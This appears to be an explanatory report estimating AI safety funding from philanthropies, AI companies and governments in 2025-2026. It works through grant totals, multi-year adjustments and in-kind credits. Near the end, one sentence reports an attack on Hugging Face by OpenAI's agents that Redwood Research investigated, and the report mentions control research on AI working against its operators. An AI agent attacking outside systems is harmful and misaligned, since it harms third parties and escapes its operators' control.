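Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (The Next Web, 2026). It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given to all causes, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

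The best source on Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding is its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It gives commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and events that bring people into the field). In September 2026 the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

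Other counts for 2025 are higher than Coefficient's own total. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient, puts the figure at over $400 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) counts $400 million across 226 public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Some of the extra $50 million is probably for AI governance, which Coefficient doesn't mention when describing its own total. But some may be for work on other risks, so the $50 million can't be used as an estimate of governance spending.

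The 2026 figure of over $1 billion for AI safety is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's expected total. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, expects Coefficient to give away $2 billion across all causes, including about $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities. Adding the AI safety money and the more than $150 million already committed to biosecurity brings the total above $2 billion, before any money for animal welfare. Berger may have been rounding, but more likely the AI figure includes commitments that Coefficient will pay in later years.

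Open calls distribute only a small part of this money. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals on the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them. It offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if the proposals were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. That is about a ninth of the year's $351 million. Coefficient's staff find most grants through their own research, which puts newcomers they haven't heard of at a disadvantage.

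Open Philanthropy accepted short expressions of interest for AI governance work from academics, non-profits, companies and individuals, and assessed them as they arrived. It expected to fund projects inside for-profit companies only rarely. A later *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline of 25 January 2026, covered law, international coordination and technical work on governance.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

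Coefficient's grants have become larger, and it approves them faster. The biggest so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant investigator. This speeds up decisions, which helps when a good researcher may have another job offer, but it means fewer people can stop a bad grant.

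### The other funders

Most figures in the table come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose compiler describes many of them as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Source of money | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351–400m | Over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | Over $60m | About $350m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Not stated | $30m | $100m |
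| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | About $30m for AI | $20–40m, all causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | About $20m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | About $10m | No figure |
| Manifund | Several donors | $6m | About $6m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Public donations | About $3m | Closed in August |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | – | $20m |
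| BlueDot Impact | Not stated | – | About $4m |
| Future of Life Institute | Largely Vitalik Buterin | No figure | No figure |
| Total of published figures | | About $500–550m | About $1.5bn |

Longview's $350 million is the least reliable of the large figures. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and the total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The bulletin's estimate doubles that increase to cover a full year, which would overstate the annual total if one or two very large gifts caused the rise. Longview reported directing over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure.

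Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, has also become a large funder in 2026. Its interests include AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes a funding call worth about $10 million that Macroscopic is working on with another foundation. The call is for research on what countries other than the US and China can do, and is open to researchers, writers and people building new projects. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the funders expect to decide within eight weeks.

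Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academics. Its 27 safety grants in 2025 averaged about $370,000. The $10 million total is the announced size of a programme, so the payments may run over several years. Much of the foundation's other AI money goes to using AI in science or making AI more capable, and belongs in neither the narrow nor the broad count. The size of its contribution to the UK's Alignment Project is unpublished.

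Smaller funders matter most to individuals and new groups. The Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds ran on donations from the public, made over 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. They totalled just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. It gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose projects independently and can fund one within days.

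A small first grant can lead to much more. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example while raising money, so it doesn't show what such grants usually lead to.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't appear in the bulletin. Much of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The institute also campaigns and does policy work, so its total spending would overstate what it gives to others. Its entry in the table is blank, so the table's total is too low by the amount of its grants.

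### How to read a grants database

A foundation's grants database usually gives each grant's recipient, purpose, amount and award date, which can be far from the date of payment. For example, Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists a 2025 award from Open Philanthropy of $6.65 million over two years for events and other programmes run by FAR.AI, the American non-profit that leads the EU's CBRN contract. The whole sum counts as an award for 2025, though it averages about $3.3 million a year.

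The biggest grants of 2026 cover several years. Coefficient Giving reports over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their operators. It also reports $68 million across three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together, the two grants add about $138 million to the awards total but only about $58 million to a typical year's spending. Awards may therefore fall sharply next year even if no grantee receives less money.

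Filtering Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety will miss some relevant ones. ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for alignment work, received about $1 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Open Philanthropy filed both this grant and FAR.AI's $6.65 million under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". It made the ARENA award in pounds, converted it to dollars and updated the amount four months later, so the listed figure depends on when the data was downloaded.

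Regranted money appears twice when both funders publish lists. FAR.AI funds academics and independent researchers nominated by trusted experts. According to its *Grantmaking* page, the money comes from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, so only the $12 million counts towards the total. Recipients' announcements also overlap with funders' lists. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

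Overlaps between the smaller funders affect the total less. Even if all of Manifund's $6 million in 2025 came from other funders in the table, removing it would lower the total by only about 1%.

Unpublished grants are a bigger problem because nobody outside the funders knows their size. The bulletin's compiler could not find a total for Coefficient's non-public AI grants. EA Funds has a sensible compromise for the Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund. It will leave grants that need privacy out of the database but include them in aggregate totals in the fund's regular reports, so readers will know how much money is missing from the list.

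Some foundations invest as well as make grants. In October 2026, Coefficient committed future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Because the proceeds may leave the field, money invested in a safety company should be listed separately from grants.

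### One funder's year: the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises giving by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is unusually detailed, so it is a good list to practise on.

Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. The method favours projects that at least one person is excited about over projects everyone finds acceptable. The median award on the list is about $240,000. The largest, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Recipients include charities, universities, individual researchers and a few companies.

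The fund recommended $34.33 million in total. Getting from there to a figure for AI safety takes three steps.

| Step | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in 2025 | – | $34.33m |
| Add early grants that exceeded the final recommendation | +$0.59m | $34.92m |
| Remove work outside AI (estimate) | –$5.2m | About $29.7m |
| Remove pledges that depend on other donors | –$9.7m | About $20.0m |

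The first adjustment is for "speculation grants", which the fund makes before the evaluators finish. If a speculation grant is larger than the final recommendation, the recipient keeps the larger sum. About half of the extra $0.59 million went to AI work.

The second adjustment requires a judgement about each recipient. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted 89 organisations by their recent work and estimated AI's share at $29.4 million (range $28.2–30.6 million). Most of the rest went to biosecurity, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA. The AI figure is closer to the broad count than the narrow one because it includes AI journalism and a university laboratory for responsible AI.

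Tallinn promised $9.71 million, nearly all of it for AI organisations, on condition that recipients also raised money elsewhere. To claim all of the $8.83 million in pledges that the fund itemised, recipients would have to raise about $15.4 million. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to receive its full $696,000. Some deadlines ran to September 2026, so part of the 2025 total could arrive a year late or never.

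A fair entry for 2025 is therefore $20–30 million awarded, some of it conditionally. This figure omits anything Tallinn gave outside the round. The fund also warns that some recommendations may never become grants and that others may appear on the list later.

The "receiving charity" column can also mislead, because many small projects have no legal charity of their own and receive money through a sponsor. Lightcone Infrastructure received $1.3 million for itself and about $1.2 million for four other projects, so its accounts could show almost twice what it had for its own work.

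The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million for 2026, with results due throughout the autumn. It had forecast only $10–20 million for 2025, so its estimate is a weak guide to the actual total. Applications closed between April and July, and applicants could wait several months for a final decision. A speculation grant can provide money sooner, and applicants need one to be sure the evaluators will consider them.

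### Closed funds and changed priorities

Private funders can leave a subject quickly. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped supporting several smaller fields through Open Philanthropy, including research on whether digital minds could be sentient. Moskovitz explained that, beyond the money, each additional field took up his attention and attracted criticism. Other funders have since entered the field, including Longview, which has a Digital Minds Fund, and Macroscopic, which supports work on AI welfare. A small group that loses its main grant can still run out of money before another funder arrives.

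The closures of 2026 had different causes. The Long-Term Future Fund closed because its managers decided to step back and donors had trusted those particular people to choose the grants, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The fund's successor started with about $1 million and typically offers grants of less than $150,000. It won't fund biosecurity or nuclear risk projects unless they also involve AI, so some former applicants have lost a possible source of funding.

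Longview also closed its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that its earlier evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't apply to a replacement with a new team and scope. Small donors therefore have fewer funds with a track record to choose from, in a year when total giving is rising sharply.

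Changes in funders' priorities have so far mostly helped AI safety, while researchers working on other risks have lost funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to support a wider range of subjects, including nuclear war and preparation for other disasters, but about 86% of its money went to AI in 2025. AI safety could lose funding if priorities change again, and its larger organisations would have far more salaries to cover.

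Even a funder that stays in the field may not renew a grant. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that a grantee was shocked to lose support after failing to understand earlier warnings about its performance. Coefficient Giving says it will keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. This is a reasonable way to run a foundation, but it means researchers with unfashionable ideas depend on the judgement of a small group.

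Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Funders have long given staff shortages as a reason for not spending more. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with critics that having too few grantmakers had limited its giving. He added that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Coefficient still names staff time as its main constraint in 2026, although faster approvals have evidently allowed it to commit much more.

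Tallinn's fund has tried to reduce reliance on its own money. Its matching pledges reward organisations that find other donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends additional grants that Tallinn did not make. The pledges work best for groups that already attract donors, because a group with no other supporters gets nothing until it finds one.

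### Ties between funders, recipients and AI companies

Some partisan organisations and political candidates can't accept certain institutional grants and need individual donors, as Astral Codex Ten points out. For example, a foundation can pay for research on an AI law, but campaigns to elect the law's supporters often need money from other sources.

A funder's reputation can also affect the groups it funds. Several of the main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned about AI, some critics called his actions part of a coordinated plot for regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in a student newspaper,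 cited shared funders and past jobs to argue that safety groups had worked together. Because the field has so few funders, shared funding is weak evidence of a plot, but it makes the accusation easy to repeat.

Berger told Smith that the effective altruism label has "a lot of baggage", though he still supports its aim. He thinks philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack paying customers or the support of most voters. That is a good defence of funding unpopular research, but it is less help to a group that needs politicians from both parties to trust its findings.

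METR is a non-profit that tests advanced models, including Anthropic's. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that it has a conflict of interest because Moskovitz's foundation money, which includes a stake in Anthropic, helps to support it through Coefficient. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models for testing.

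Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient. These replies address the suggestion of private profit, but not the milder concern that a foundation that gains when Anthropic's value rises also supports people who judge Anthropic's models. That concern is a reason for METR to publish its methods and funding in detail, but it isn't evidence that METR softened a result.

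The same investments make the funding less secure. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen asked other people in the field how likely AI companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years, and one thought the chance was at least 10%. Another suggested that a crash might matter less because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. That may be true of the most urgent work, but research groups would still have salaries to pay, and several of their funders could become poorer at the same time.

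## What AI companies spend

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together probably spend between $0.5 billion and $3.4 billion a year on their own safety work, at 2026 rates. The range is wide because none of them publishes the figure. Their traceable cash grants to outside safety researchers are far smaller, at about $2 million from OpenAI in 2024 and $7.5 million in 2026. Founders, staff and a foundation have also pledged to give charity company shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars on paper, but very little of that money can be traced to safety work so far.

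### Why there is no audited figure

Accounting rules don't require companies to report safety spending separately, and auditors check the categories a company uses, such as research or computing. Google DeepMind's costs are part of Alphabet's accounts, and OpenAI's shares don't yet trade publicly. Anthropic had to disclose much more when it prepared to list its shares, but the draft prospectus seen by Reuters included no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, Anthropic warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled people.

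Even a company that wanted to publish a figure would find it hard to decide what to include. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Delaying a model over safety concerns can also cost a company a lot of revenue that wouldn't appear in a safety budget. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

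AI companies' promises are weaker evidence of what they spend on safety than accounts would be. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team within a year.

### An estimate from staff and computing

The usual method is to multiply the number of safety staff by the cost of each one, then add the computing they use.

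The newest count of safety staff is in Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. Olson calls her figures a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The low case uses the total without xAI, about 370.

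The true number of safety staff is probably higher, because an outsider can count the members of known safety teams but will miss engineers who spend half their time on safeguards. The companies have also grown since March. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. The high case therefore assumes 1,000 safety staff at the three companies. The cost per person, including shares, is a guess in both cases.

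The most useful published figure on computing comes from Anthropic, which reported that 6% of its computing for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12% for the part of that work driven by AI systems, but the 6% figure is better to use because it covers all of the work. Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety, so the low case uses 3%, half the reported share.

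The company's bill for computing and infrastructure was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or $17.9 billion a year at that rate. Much of that pays for answering customers' requests, so the estimate assumes research and development accounts for 30% of the bill in the low case and 60% in the high case. It also assumes OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend half as much as Anthropic on safety computing in the low case, and the same amount in the high case.

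| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the three companies | 370 | 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of each (guess) | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| Staff cost | $185m | $1.5bn |
| Anthropic's computing bill, 2026 rate | $17.9bn | $17.9bn |
| Share for research and development (guess) | 30% | 60% |
| Share of that for safety | 3% | 6% |
| Anthropic's safety computing | $161m | $644m |
| Safety computing at all three | $322m | $1.9bn |
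| Total | About $0.5bn | About $3.4bn |

Computing makes up more than half of the total in both cases, so comparing headcount alone would miss most of the spending. If OpenAI and Google each published the share of computing they give to safety, that would narrow the range more than a better staff count would.

Other methods are weaker. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a machine-written wiki, puts safety at 5–8% of Anthropic's budget. Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 were about $12.7 billion, which would mean roughly $630 million to $1 billion for safety. But $7.33 billion of the company's spending that year went to computing, and even with the high-case shares, only about $264 million of that would have been for safety. The remaining $370 million or more would have to be mostly staff costs. Even if all 170 people Olson counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had worked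 for Anthropic, that would be over $2 million each. Either Olson's count missed most of the staff or the wiki's percentage is too high.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures publications instead. It uses a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work. The results can show changes in what a company chooses to publish, but they are a poor measure of spending. A paper by two people counts as much as one by fifty, and companies have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret, which would make safety's share look too large.

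### Grants and fellowships for outsiders

The companies' best-known joint effort is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The fund started that year with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists.

OpenAI's non-profit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). This was almost certainly the Forum's fund, which Meridian administered. The non-profit also gave $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling superhuman AI. The two grants made up about a quarter of the $7.6 million it gave away that year. The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, so a total for companies and foundations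 should count these grants only once.

OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in 2026 was nearly four times the two grants combined. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays outside researchers to work on safety with its staff for several months. If it took 60 fellows a year and spent $125,000 on pay and computing for each, the fellowship would cost $7.5 million a year, but both figures are guesses. Fellowships are hard to classify as internal or external spending because the fellows aren't permanent employees, yet they usually work on questions that interest the company.

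### What £200 million in credits is worth

The AI Biosecurity Lab, whose work is not included in either count of AI safety, is the clearest recent case of in-kind support. The British government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million (about $268 million). Press reports, including CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, describe the companies' contribution only as model credits. The government's own text, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, gives more detail.

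| Contributor | Announced value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100m | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100m | Computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100m | Model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | Research collaboration and possible model access |
| Basecamp Research | No figure | Access to its biology models and expertise |

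Someone who added up the announced values would get a £300 million laboratory, but it can use only a third of that to hire a biologist or buy a freezer. (Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, shows another way to get the sum wrong. The syndicated article prints every amount in euros, although its conversion of 100 million into $134 million is right only for pounds.)

Credits valued at list price are worth less than the same amount of cash because they buy only the giver's models, even when a competitor's would be better or cheaper. Large customers also often negotiate discounts, so the laboratory might have paid less than list price. Credits can expire, and the laboratory may not need all of those the companies have offered. Using invented percentages, if it used 75% of the £200 million and would otherwise have paid 60% of list price for that use, the credits would be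 worth £90 million to it.

The companies also give up less than £200 million. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs, including the cost of training new models, were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At the same ratio, £200 million of model use would cost about £110 million to provide, and any credits the laboratory left unused would cost almost nothing. Credits also bring in customers. OpenAI offered up to $25 million of them with the launch of a cybersecurity model on Amazon's cloud, according to a headline carried by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

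A company can also give a laboratory things it couldn't buy, such as special access to models. Public versions of advanced models often refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, so a biosecurity researcher may value this access more than a larger budget.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has the largest fortune in this field. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It started that year with about $14 million on hand. The $167 billion consists of shares and rights to shares, so to give it away the Foundation must sell them, borrow against them or donate the shares themselves.

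The OpenAI Foundation promised in October 2025 to spend $25 billion on health and "AI resilience" but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

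Most of the OpenAI Foundation's traceable money has gone to subjects other than AI safety. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 community groups that December, which leaves about $500,000 for everything else, including safety. In 2026 it gave a further $9.5 million to groups using AI in areas such as health. It then gave $50 million to 163 non-profits working in community services, the arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

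The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers biosecurity and the protection of young users as well as model safety, which the Foundation defines as independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting problems. Only model safety clearly fits the narrow count, and the Foundation has published no budget for it. If model safety received 10% of the $1 billion, a share invented for illustration, it would get $100 million, about fifty times what the non-profit gave for safety in 2024.

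The Foundation's main effect may also come from something other than grants. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI pursues its charitable mission, because people also need to ask whether its product serves humanity. A board that made OpenAI delay a dangerous model might do more for safety than a large grant programme, though it wouldn't pay an outside researcher's salary.

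### Anthropic's shares, founders and staff

In October 2026 Anthropic committed about 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts this at 846.8 million shares, worth about $63 billion at an assumed price of $74. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it can decide how to use it. The company has mentioned large donations to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people, giving the effects of AI on jobs as an example. The plan needed stockholders' approval, and the fund is not allowed to pay for lobbying or political campaigns, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

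Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half of its employees take part in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. Together with the new fund, these pledges cover roughly 20% of the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). At the price used above, that share is worth about $250 billion.

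The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. The founders can fulfil them without giving up control, because each can sell or donate up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still vote the special share that controls the company. The prospectus also describes a class of staff shares with votes on special matters, and thezvi reports that each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

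| Source | Promised | Paid | Traceable to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI non-profit, 2024 | – | $7.6m | About $2m |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $25bn, no time frame | About $41m | At most about $0.5m |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | At least $1bn | Several hundred million dollars | No figure |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $63bn in shares | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic founders | 80% of their wealth | No figure | No figure |
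| Anthropic staff | Shares, with company matching | No figure | No figure |

A large part of this money depends on the companies selling shares to the public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to two such listings. That forecast is for philanthropy in general, and much of the money could go to global health, animal welfare or other causes the donors care about.

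Some recipients also remember the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, after which its bankruptcy lawyers sought to recover grants from charities. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the argument that this couldn't happen with Anthropic, because its employees earned their shares legitimately. That should protect money already given, but charities that hire staff expecting future donations would still struggle to pay them if the share price fell. Many employees seem to be in no hurry to sell, since buyers have reportedly struggled to find sellers.

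### Who chooses the questions

The objection to company money in the Alignment Project, that funders with a product to sell influence which questions researchers ask, also applies to the OpenAI Foundation. Granted AI, a blog for grant applicants, compares it with the Ford Foundation. Research that makes AI models safer may well help OpenAI, whereas the Ford Foundation's grants for criminal justice reform do not plausibly help to sell Ford cars. Granted AI also reported that Catherine Bracy, founder of the campaign group TechEquity, called the OpenAI Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

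OpenAI says frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The company also says independent work is essential, because outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit one company's plans. These are good reasons for companies to share models and computing, and perhaps to help pay for outside work, but not for a company to choose the projects.

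The evidence on both sides is limited. The Alignment Project's first round offers some support for the companies, since much of its research is too general to threaten any one of them. Critics can cite reviews of drug trials, which have repeatedly found that company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. There doesn't appear to be a similar comparison for AI safety, where the bias could be smaller or take a different form because most alignment research doesn't test one company's product against another's.

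People also move between the companies and the governments that check their work. Matt Clifford, who praised the Biosecurity Lab on Anthropic's behalf, had been the British Prime Minister's adviser on AI. His move makes it harder for the public to see the government and the company as separate judges of a model's safety, though it doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly.

Outside money has paid for at least some unwelcome scrutiny. Redwood Research, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Such an investigation also requires records that only the company holds, so even a group that takes no company money needs some help from the company. Written guarantees of access to those records would help such groups more than a ban on company funding alone.

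## Public and private money on one scale

Governments paid outside researchers an estimated $27–65 million in 2025 for work on the safety of advanced AI, probably about a tenth of the $375–550 million that philanthropic funders gave. Including what governments spend on their own testers and staff brings the public total to roughly $160–195 million, somewhere between a third and a half of philanthropic giving. AI companies spend at least twice as much in-house as all the governments combined.

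### The year and the exchange rates

Most of the sources cover 2025, though not the same twelve months. The British figures are for the financial year 2025/26. CAISI had $10 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, so either year gives the same figure. The only usable EU figure is the yearly value of the AI Office's contracts, some of which started in 2026.

The estimate of $0.5–3.4 billion for the companies uses Anthropic's computing bill for 2026, which was more than twice the 2025 bill of $7.33 billion. Using the 2025 bill instead lowers the range to about $0.3–2.3 billion. The top of that range is probably still too high, because it keeps the guess of 1,000 safety staff even though the companies were smaller in 2025.

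In October 2026 Hürriyet Daily News converted AISI's extra £120 million into $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. The rate was the same in February, when OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant that the UK government valued at £5.6 million. The other rates here are round assumptions: $1.15 to the euro, and 70, 65 and 77 US cents to the Canadian, Australian and Singapore dollars. If all four were wrong by 10%, the government total would change by less than $5 million.

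### The comparison

All figures are in US dollars for one year, 2025 or the nearest available.

| Funder | In-house | Outside, narrow count | Outside, broad count | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | $67–86m | $21–52m | $23–58m | AISI's total is budgeted, but its split is an estimate. ARIA's programme is announced money |
| US | $10m | $0–5m | $0–5m | CAISI's budget is a legal maximum. DARPA, IARPA and most of NSF are missing |
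| EU | $6m | $3m | $3–8m | Staff costs are a guess and contract values an estimate. Most of Horizon Europe is missing |
| Other governments | About $25m | $3–5m | $5–15m | Announced sums for three countries, guesses for two |
| All governments | $108–127m | $27–65m | $31–86m | |
| Philanthropic funders | – | $375–550m | At least $375–550m | Mostly the funders' own totals, with some outside estimates |
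| AI companies | $0.3–2.3bn | $3–15m | $3–15m | In-house spending is a rough estimate. One large grant is published |
| Credits and computing (not added) | No figure | Up to $7m | Up to $37m | List prices and programme budgets |

AISI's grants and staff are funded from the same budget, so the high figure for its outside funding corresponds to the low figure for its in-house spending. Adding the two high figures would count some of the money twice. AISI's spending on contractors is in the in-house column because nobody has published what it pays them.

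The philanthropic funders have no in-house figure. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts their AI safety staff at roughly 110 people, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, but these people choose and manage grants instead of doing research.

### Adjustments to the published figures

Multi-year grants make the biggest difference. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. If every grant lasts two years and is paid evenly, it paid out half of the two years' combined commitments in 2025, or about $260 million. The same method reduces Longview's 2025 figure from $60 million to about $45 million, since it gave less than half as much in 2024. With the smaller funders unchanged, the philanthropic total falls from $500–550 million to about $395 million. The two-year length is an assumption, and longer grants would lower the total further.

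AISI awarded most of its grants close together, so they need the same treatment. The low figure is their annual average over the three financial years to March 2027, and the high figure counts them all in 2025/26.

Spread over the life of the programme, ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI comes to about £12 million a year over five years or £20 million a year over three. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the recipients as research teams, including experts in category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification), so this is outside funding. AISI's grants, on the narrow count, come to £3–15 million a year. If ARIA spends what it announced, it is the larger funder of outside researchers, although AISI gets nearly all the attention.

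More than half of the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) may be private. The UK row includes an estimated £5–10 million from AISI and £2–4 million from UKRI, ARIA and the Australian institute. OpenAI's $7.5 million is in the companies' row, and the charities' contributions should already be in the philanthropic total. Counting the whole £27 million as public would raise the high figure for governments by about $17 million, or a quarter.

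The only identifiable outside funding in the narrow US count is what remains of NSF's $20 million programme. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million, according to Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023). The other $15 million would be $5 million a year if the grants last three years. The low figure is zero because NSF may have paid out or ended most of the grants before 2025.

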